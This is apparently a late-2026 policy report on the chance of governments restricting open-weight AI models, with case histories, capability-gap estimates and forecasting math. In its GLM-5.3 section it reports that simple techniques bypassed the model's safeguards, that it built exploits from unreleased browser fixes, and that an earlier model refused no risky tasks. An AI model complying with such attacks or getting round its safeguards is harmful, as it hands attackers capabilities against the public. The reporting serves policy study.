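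Officials could draw opposite conclusions from the release of Kimi K3. The model was well behind the frontier, which weakened the case for emergency measures, but it had no effective protection against misuse. Neither Washington nor Beijing stopped the release. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model up to that point.

The evidence became more alarming within weeks. On 14 August Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the weights before the end of August, weeks before Beijing published its draft catalogue. In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

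Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports the result as 50 working exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts and never worked against Anthropic's protected models.

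Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from that conclusion, but researchers elsewhere found much the same:

- The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, its best result for any open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading models.
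- On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that put its ability to write attack code at more than double its predecessor's, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 repairs that the maker of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. It worked backwards from the repairs and built attacks on six recent versions, for roughly $1,000 each.

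There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test of GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. The model was a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks and refused none of the risky ones. That shows weak safeguards, but it does not show that the model could help someone make a weapon.

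Washington did not restrict GLM-5.3, even though nobody could switch it off the way Anthropic had switched off Fable 5. A bad test result would be more likely to lead to restrictions if it came before release and concerned an American developer's model. But the August framework exempts American open-weight models from testing before release, so officials may learn of a dangerous ability only after release, when it is too late to use their strongest tool.

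Official tests could matter most in the EU, because the AI Act lets the European Commission order action based on its own evaluation. No past case shows how readily it would do so.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

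The companies told the US government about the discovery before they announced it. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards, which suggests that the companies and officials had coordinated. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

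Voluntary restraint agreed with government may make restrictions less likely, since it gives officials the secrecy they want without a rule. Under a similar arrangement in the early 1980s, cryptographers could choose to submit their papers to the NSA.

Two companies found the weaknesses independently, so a third may find them too. If an open-weight model could find them, keeping the method secret would achieve little. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will probably take longer. If an open-weight model with this ability arrived before these moves were complete, governments would have a strong reason to restrict such models suddenly.

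### A move by the rival power

A government may restrict a technology to retaliate, to gain a bargaining chip, or because a rival's action makes its own easier to defend. The clearest case is China's restriction on recommendation algorithms after the TikTok order of 2020. Washington's ban on Nvidia's H20 chip was probably a response to DeepSeek's chatbot. In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's launch, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions.

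China's latest move is the October draft, which the ministries had apparently not finalised by early December. In the United States, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice. The government was relying on procurement bans and support for American open models, alongside technical defences by the companies.

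A rival's restriction is hard to interpret as a signal because it can make openness more attractive. After Washington limited access to closed American models in June, the news agency AFP reported growing interest in open ones, many of them Chinese. Beijing had good reason to keep supplying them, because if China closed its best models, American officials might see a chance to replace them with open American ones.

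China could also follow the American example. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) in July that as the risks of open models approached those of Mythos, China might "make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. Three months later Beijing drafted controls on such models, but the draft would license open releases automatically.

### A harmful incident traced to an open model

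A disaster linked to a downloaded model would be the easiest signal to recognise. Public anger would give officials a reason to act, and they would know what to restrict if the model were identified. However, of the five earlier shocks in which people died or a safety system failed, only the laboratory accidents of 2014 led to a restriction within two years.

#### The attacks of autumn 2026

The latest evidence is a wave of smaller attacks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October,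 up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* says many are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

None of this had led to a ban on open models by early December. One reason is that the agencies described a problem that called for better defences. The British centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a similar call to action in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took that call to mean that the agencies no longer believed they could keep such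 abilities away from malicious users.

According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, believes that as of 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks the lack of attributions weakens the case for a ban, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe. A company that hosts a closed model can search its records for an attacker's requests, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on the attacker's own machine. Public attributions will therefore tend to name closed models, as with the July break-in at Hugging Face.

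A ban would also have mainly affected people who obey the law. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Security teams use the same models to investigate attacks.

The FBI's warning came only 11 days after the British report, while the 2014 pause came about three months after far more visible failures. There was no ban by early December, so these attacks did not cause an immediate reversal, but they could still contribute to a later one. An attack that closed hospitals or cut off electricity, with an open model found on the attacker's computer, would be a much stronger signal than another rise in the totals.

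#### Which harms would move Beijing

Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, thinks the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to close its models because dissidents can use them, though foreign observers often expect it to. The state watches the platforms that dissidents would need, and developers train some political discipline into the models. He argues that discontent strong enough to overwhelm the state's controls would threaten the party with or without AI.

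He considers cyber harm to Chinese interests a more likely reason for restrictions. An open model could help criminals or hostile governments attack important Chinese systems, and a disaster elsewhere that people blamed on a Chinese model could damage China's reputation, as the COVID-19 pandemic did. But he thinks the threshold for restrictions may be high, because China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers and an attacker needs expertise and computing power as well as a model.

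Webster also expects that a demonstration of AI-assisted work on a pathogen could alarm China's leadership, though officials might respond by requiring developers to remove dangerous material from training data. Because Chinese models trail American ones, officials may believe that any catastrophe will happen in the United States first, leaving them time to block the next release.

He published this on 17 August and asked what Beijing would do if a Chinese release became as capable as Mythos. Chinese officials partly answered that question before the end of the month, when they let Z.ai publish the weights of GLM-5.3, so ability alone did not cause a ban. The October draft addresses malicious code, which fits his view that cyber harm matters more than dissent, but no official has tied the draft to GLM-5.3.

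Webster's point about resources looks weaker since the Firefox experiment, in which GLM-5.3 did most of the expert work for the price of a laptop. The people running it still had to know where to look, though. Webster also questions the search for a trigger. Foreigners may keep predicting a crackdown because of their own theories about what Chinese leaders fear, and officials may keep judging that the benefits outweigh the risks.

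### A narrower gap between open and closed models

While only closed models have a dangerous ability, defenders can use it to repair their systems before open-weight models gain it. The British institute calls this period preparation time, and it gets shorter as the gap between closed and open-weight models narrows.

Most estimates of how far open models trail closed ones count the months between an open model's release and that of the closed model it matches. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used this method in July on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and a closed model nearly seven months older on the networks. The institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI compares models in a similar way. Epoch AI, a research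 group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Source | Date | What it compared | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
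| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |

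These figures do not show the gap narrowing steadily. Estimates of the gap in general ability range from three to eight months, depending on who measured it, and Epoch AI's figure rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. For hacking, the British institute found that the gap had clearly narrowed by mid-2026, but Epoch AI's later estimate, made with a different method, is at the top of the institute's range.

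The estimated gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so estimates that rely on them probably understate the gap.

Even if the gap between open and closed models stayed constant, open models would reach any given level of danger a few months after closed ones. The closed model Mythos Preview appeared in April, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 appeared before the end of August. The size of the gap is therefore a better guide to when a problem will arise than to whether governments will respond.

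There is little historical evidence for this signal. As foreign encryption caught up with American products in the 1990s, the US government loosened its controls because restricting American companies no longer protected much. A narrow gap between open and closed models could likewise persuade officials to stop restricting closed models. It could also end the August exemption, which is easier to defend while American open models are too weak to cause concern. In December, Raschka estimated that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, twice as far as the best Chinese open model.

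### A change in official vocabulary

New official language can show that the leadership has settled on a view before ministries write the rules. This signal is most reliable in China, where agencies follow the leadership's wording. The party's new phrase about the "disorderly expansion of capital" signaled most of the platform campaign in advance, but not the decision on Ant.

Legal scholars and state media publicly discussed tiered controls on AI for months before the October draft, which was an earlier warning. By August, Cheung and Wang had concluded that Beijing was converging on a system that would let companies freely release basic models, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive models in China. They were right about the tiers, but the draft offered an automatic licence where they expected a review.

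Individual phrases are easy to misread. In a July speech, Xi called for both openness and control, and his word for control covers more than the danger of an AI system acting on its own. If he kept control and dropped openness in later speeches, that would be a stronger sign of coming restrictions than a new slogan would be.

Official statements have been a less reliable guide in Washington, where Janet Reno denied relaxing the encryption rules in 1999 and the White House denied licensing AI models in 2026.

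### Losses to domestic AI firms

Free models take customers from companies that sell access to closed ones, and those companies can ask the state for help. By mid-November, Chinese models had led traffic on OpenRouter for 29 weeks, probably in large part because of price. UK AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

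In earlier cases, commercial losses mostly led governments to loosen controls, because the controls had caused the losses. American software companies lost sales to foreign encryption products, and Nvidia lost its Chinese customers. The losses from open models come from openness itself, and in no case in the record did a government restrict a technology mainly to protect firms from such losses. The closest case is the July threat against Moonshot, which had not led to a designation by mid-October.

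The American industry is also divided. According to Lawfare, more than 230 other companies and organisations now back the July letter against broad restrictions alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, up from 77 when it appeared. The companies most exposed to distillation can partly protect themselves. In October, according to Zhou, Anthropic stopped users from altering the record of earlier exchanges with its models, a trick that had helped copiers extract the models' reasoning.

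When a Chinese company closes a model for its own reasons, observers can mistake the decision for state policy. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 behind its API, probably to win customers for its cloud business. With Qwen 3.8, it went back to publishing the weights of its top models and asked outside companies that host them for a share of the revenue.

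## How well reversals can be predicted

A forecast of a policy reversal can be right or wrong on four separate points: the direction of the change (towards restriction or release), its timing, the instrument officials use, and its scope (how much the new policy covers). In the three histories, informed people often foresaw the direction years ahead. They rarely knew the timing until officials set a date, and they tended to expect a smaller change than the one that came. Forecasts about open-weight models have mostly overestimated the scope.

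### What people expected in the three histories

In 1996 the National Research Council's encryption committee came close to predicting the American reversal when it advised the government to loosen its export rules. The government eventually did, but its January 2000 rule went much further than the gradual rise from 56 bits that the committee had recommended. The change was also slow to come, and the government imposed key-recovery conditions in December 1996.

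The timing of the reversal became predictable once Vice President Gore called for a review by September 1999, the month officials announced the new policy. A scheduled review is the best guide to timing in any of the three histories, though it does not indicate what officials will decide.

Biologists had warned about experiments like Fouchier's long before 2011. Gerald Fink's committee had proposed reviewing seven kinds of experiment, including work that makes a pathogen spread more easily, and in 2007 the biosecurity board proposed a sensible federal review system. The government still had not adopted that system when the bird flu manuscripts arrived.

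Michael Osterholm predicted in 2012 that the board had only postponed the argument until the next manuscript. The argument returned two years later, but because of laboratory accidents rather than a new manuscript.

#### What share prices show about Ant and the tutoring ban

Investors back their expectations with money, so their surprise is easier to measure. China's central bank had been drafting stricter rules for companies like Ant since 2018, but in October 2020 investors still agreed to a price that treated Ant as a technology company. The stock exchange halted the share sale 11 days later.

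Economists measure this kind of surprise with an event study. They estimate how a share usually moves with the wider market, use that to predict its return on the day of an announcement, and subtract the prediction from the actual return to get the abnormal return. The abnormal return depends on how harmful the news was and how much investors had expected it. Suppose a restriction would cut a share's value from V to W, and investors give it a probability p. Before the announcement, the share should trade at pW + (1 − p)V. The announcement then lowers the price to W, a drop of (1 − p)(V − W). A large drop therefore means that the measure was both harmful and unexpected, while a small drop could mean that it was harmless or that investors expected it.

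The price changes around the Chinese measures were so large that adjusting for the wider market would not change the overall pattern. Alibaba owned about a third of Ant, and its shares fell about 8% in New York on the day the exchange halted Ant's listing. They fell about 13% on 24 December, when the market regulator opened its antitrust case against Alibaba. The Politburo had published its warning about the disorderly expansion of capital 13 days earlier, but most investors evidently had not taken it as a threat to Alibaba. The shares rose in April 2021 when the regulator announced a fine of almost $2.8 billion, because investors had come to fear something worse.

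Investors can foresee a restriction without foreseeing its scope. Before the tutoring ban, they expected tighter rules but not the abolition of the industry's business model. Shares in TAL Education, one of the largest tutoring companies, lost about three-quarters of their value between February 2021 and 22 July. Some of that reflected a general fall in Chinese technology shares, but officials had also been criticising the industry for months. On 23 July, as reports of the new policy spread, the shares lost about 70% of their remaining value.

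### Forecasts about open-weight models

Webster recounts that observers have speculated since DeepSeek's January 2025 release that Beijing would eventually force its companies to close their models. Companies kept publishing weights for the 21 months before the October draft, and they have published more since. The forecast has no deadline, so nobody can prove it wrong. The draft could make it right about direction, since developers of the largest models would need a licence, but it is wrong so far about scope, because officials would grant that licence automatically.

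Webster doubts that the question is a good one. He compares it to American political scientists asking when a richer China would become democratic, which a former professor of his had likened to waiting for Godot. Webster would rather explain Chinese politics as it is. This is a sound way to understand the policy, but it does not help a company deciding whether to build a product on Chinese models. A forecast of "no change" would also have been right for Ant until the week of the speech.

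Forecasts with a stated condition or mechanism have done better. On 8 July Shen reported analysts' warnings that a regulatory response might be coming, and the draft appeared about three months later. The warnings deserve only modest credit, since Reuters had reported the commerce ministry's talks with companies on 7 July. In August, Cheung and Wang correctly expected controls in tiers but thought frontier models would face a security review. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has suggested to Webster that a major incident could make Beijing stop the most advanced releases without closing every model. Later events could test his forecast because it has a specific trigger and a limited scope.

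#### The listing that "seems certain"

Uren made the most confident forecast about Washington, writing on 24 July that it "seems certain" to blacklist some Chinese companies through the Entity List to protect American investment in frontier AI. Zhou found that the government had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by 15 October, and it had apparently still not done so by early December. According to Bot Mutiny, its late-November listings concerned the risk of chip diversion.

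Uren had good evidence, because two senior officials had threatened action within hours of each other. But Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, had reported in June that a panel of several agencies had already approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The relationship with China was therefore the obstacle, and threats on social media did not change that. The June report suggests that trade diplomacy explains more of Washington's restraint towards Chinese developers than officials' public statements imply.

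Uren also suspected that the "golden age" of frequent, highly capable open releases was ending. Z.ai, Moonshot and others have since released more powerful models than those he wrote about.

Talk of an outright ban was at its loudest in the last week of July. Fortune (2026) called it the main topic in the AI industry, and reported that the administration was considering the idea with a small group of advisers. Other proposals, according to Just Security, included:

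- an emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models
- a ban on using them in government systems
- warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators
- disclosure requirements
- informal pressure, such as summoning companies before hostile congressional committees

A forecaster following Kingdon's theory would have watched for finished drafts, but there were too many to tell which one officials would choose, or whether they would choose any.

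Restriction has advanced furthest in government purchasing. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to prohibit models associated with ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and models substantially derived from theirs. Both were still proposals when Zhou described them. He also reports that David Sacks thought the AI companies' own defences could reduce the need for quick government action. Anthropic had just announced that new safeguards cut the reasoning text that copiers could extract from its models by 90% to 99%, which forecasters could not have known in July.

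Restrictions could also come more slowly. In a joint report of 20 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) compares Chinese open models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress barred it from federal contracting only in 2018. If Chinese models follow the same course, a forecast that Washington will restrict them could be right but no help in planning for next year. The headings of the report's recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, and imposing costs on "illicit extraction", but not banning public use.

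The table marks each expectation on the four points, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Expectation | Direction | Timing | Instrument | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on encryption, 1996 | Right | No date; took more than three years | Right | Too small |
| Proposals to review dangerous biology, 2003 and 2007 | Right | No date; took until 2012 | Right at first | Too small |
| Price of Ant's shares, October 2020 | Wrong | | | |
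| Price of tutoring shares before 23 July 2021 | Right | Roughly right | Unclear | Too small |
| China will close its models, since January 2025 | Right if the draft takes effect | No date | Seldom stated | Too large so far |
| China will adopt tiers, August 2026 | Right | Two months before the draft | Partly right | Too strict |
| Entity List action over AI models, July 2026 | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | Wrong so far | |

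### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%. Unlike a newspaper column, a contract has a deadline and written rules, so its forecast can be scored for accuracy.

Forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the figure.) If Uren's "seems certain" meant a 95% chance of a listing by the end of 2026, the forecast would score about 0.90 unless a listing happens by then.

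Traders on two exchanges bet on how long the June controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 would last. About a week after they began, Kalshi reported that its traders put the chance of restored access at 57% before 1 July, 67% before 10 July and 75% before 17 July. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return on 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. On a strict reading, access returned one day too late to meet the terms of the earliest contract.

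Those were reasonable forecasts. Traders on Polymarket, a rival exchange, did much worse closer to the event. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by July 3?*, a page that mirrors Polymarket's prices, shows 99% on the afternoon of 1 July, up about 75 points in a day. So on 30 June, hours before the decision, traders put the chance of restoration by 3 July at only about 24%. They had a public clue that it was close. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials had let more than 100 American companies and agencies use the sister model, Mythos 5, the week before.

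The start of the controls would have been even harder to time, because nobody could have predicted the date from published indicators. According to Kalshi, Amazon's chief executive reportedly called officials on a Thursday about the weakness his researchers had found. Anthropic's chief executive argued the company's case in three calls with cabinet members, and the order came the next day.

Three Orrery questions on wider American restrictions remain open until 31 December. *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* had a price of 44% on 4 July, just after the Fable 5 episode. *US Government removes public access to a major Chinese AI model* had a price of 22% at about the same time, and *US government bans an open source AI model in 2026?* had a price of 17% on 15 July.

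| Question | Estimate | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 back before 1 July | 57%, mid-June | No, by a day | 0.32 |
| Fable 5 back before 10 July | 67%, mid-June | Yes | 0.11 |
| Fable 5 back before 17 July | 75%, mid-June | Yes | 0.06 |
| Fable 5 back for US customers by 3 July | About 24%, 30 June | Yes | 0.58 |
| US action removes another major model in 2026 | 44%, 4 July | Apparently none by early December | 0.19 if none by the deadline |
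| US action removes a major Chinese model in 2026 | 22%, early July | Apparently none by early December | 0.05 if none by the deadline |
| US bans an open-source model in 2026 | 17%, 15 July | Apparently none by early December | 0.03 if none by the deadline |

The exact rules matter as much as the prices. The question on open-source models requires a formal act intended to stop the general public from using a model. A procurement ban or removal from a single website would not count. The question on "another major AI model" counts any government action that removes a model from public access, even briefly and even if the general public was not the target. A repeat of the June order, which formally concerned foreigners, would qualify.

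The prices for the open-source and Chinese questions are also weak evidence, because hardly anyone had traded. Only about $262 had been traded on the open-source ban and $25 on the Chinese model, so one person could have moved either price with a small bet. Both prices also predate the launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July and the threats that followed. Trading was much heavier in early 2025, when 918 traders exchanged $547,000 on whether Washington would ban DeepSeek's models for most Americans by 31 March, according to Struct, which tracks Polymarket. Struct also reports that a version with a June deadline attracted another $162,000. No such ban took effect.

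Metaculus forecasters, who do not bet money, were right about a related question, but perhaps only because of its deadline. In January 2024, will_aldred asked in *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (2024) whether the US would impose restrictions before 2025. The community estimate was 1%, and the question resolved as "no", for a nearly perfect score. Since 19 November 2026, however, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Because this restriction came 23 months after the deadline, someone who had confidently answered "yes" in 2024 would have scored very badly, despite understanding where policy was heading.

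In October 2025, traders on Manifold, which uses play money, gave a 37% chance that at least three prominent American politicians would call for a ban on open-weight models by March 2026 (Manifold's *By March 2026, will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight*). Public statements come before laws and are more frequent, so forecasters who predict them get feedback sooner.

### What research on political forecasting found

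The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over some two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did little better than someone who gave every outcome equal odds, and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. A forecaster who is sure that the Communist Party always chooses control, or that Washington always gives in to industry, is making the mistake of relying on one big theory.

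Tetlock's later work was more encouraging about short-term forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament whose questions had fixed deadlines, mostly within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Its best forecasters, called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary participants were 100 days ahead. They usually started from a base rate and made frequent small adjustments. But Tetlock noted that the accuracy of experts in his earlier study had fallen towards chance by about five years out.

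Some events can be predicted further ahead than others. In a 2023 study, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting which borders would change. Acquiring a bomb takes years of visible preparation, and the capabilities of open models also grow slowly. A leader's decision to restrict those models is probably harder to predict, like a border change.

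### A worked example

A forecaster could ask whether the Chinese government will block the publication of a new open-weight model between December 2026 and December 2027. Refusing a registration or licence would count as blocking, and so would a rule that prohibits such releases.

Predictions can start from a base rate of 33%, since 4 of the 12 shocks counted earlier led to restriction within two years.

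The next step is to adjust for one signal, a rule or review body that already exists for this kind of decision. Beijing has had one since October. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(restriction | signal) = P(signal | restriction) × P(restriction) ÷ P(signal)

In the record, the signal was present in all 4 shocks that led to restriction and in 3 of the 8 that did not. Those figures would raise the probability of restriction to 4 out of 7, or 57%, when the signal is present. But 4 cases are too few to conclude that the signal is present in every shock that leads to restriction. With more cautious, illustrative rates of 80% for those shocks and 40% for the others, the probability is 0.8 × 0.33 ÷ (0.8 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.67), or 50%.

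The 50% estimate is the probability of restriction after a shock, but a forecast for the next twelve months also has to allow for there being no shock. Suppose the chance of a shock is 40%, a number invented for this example. All four quick restrictions came within about three months of the shock, so a restriction prompted by a shock in the last quarter would probably come after the year ends. Counting only shocks in the first three quarters gives 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 15%. Governments sometimes act without a visible shock, as Britain did with Apple. If the chance of that in a year without a shock is 5%, also an illustrative number, it adds 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%, for a forecast of 18%.

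The forecast is sensitive to its inputs. Jack Ma's speech and DeepSeek's chatbot are in the count only because restrictions followed them. Without them, the base rate is 2 in 10 and the forecast drops to 13%. With the original base rate and an 80% chance of a shock, the forecast rises to 31%. The chance of a shock is the least certain input, and it also depends on what a forecaster counts as a shock. Someone who thinks the cyberattacks of autumn 2026 already qualify would start with a forecast near 50% and lower it with each month that passes without a restriction.

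If Beijing blocks no releases by December 2027, a forecast of an 18% chance that it would block one will get a Brier score of 0.03, where lower is better. If it does block one, the score will be 0.67. A rival who said 60% would score 0.36 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. One outcome is not enough to tell who reasoned better, because events with a probability of 18% happen about one time in six. Smaller disagreements are nearly impossible to settle. If 18% is the true probability, a forecaster who says 18% beats one who says 13% by an average of only 0.0025 per question, while the difference between their scores varies by about 0.04 from one question to the next. Separating them with reasonable confidence would take more than 900 independent questions, and the three histories contain only eight reversals.

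#### Reading the probability backwards

Looking only at reversals makes it easy to overestimate how well a shock and a usable instrument predict a restriction. Every quick restriction in the record followed a shock, and officials had a usable instrument each time. But on the broader definition of an instrument, which includes the power to withhold research money, officials had one after 10 of the 12 shocks and imposed a restriction after only 4 of those 10, or 40%.

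The gap is probably much wider for shocks themselves, since nobody keeps a full list of the alarming events that governments ignored. Suppose there are 120 alarming events and 12 restrictions, and 10 of the restrictions each follow a different event. A historian who studies the restrictions will find a shock behind 83% of them, but a forecaster who has just seen an alarming event should put the chance of a restriction at only 8%. By Bayes' rule, if shocks are ten times as common as restrictions and each shock can set off at most one, no more than a tenth of shocks can lead to a restriction, even if a shock precedes every restriction.
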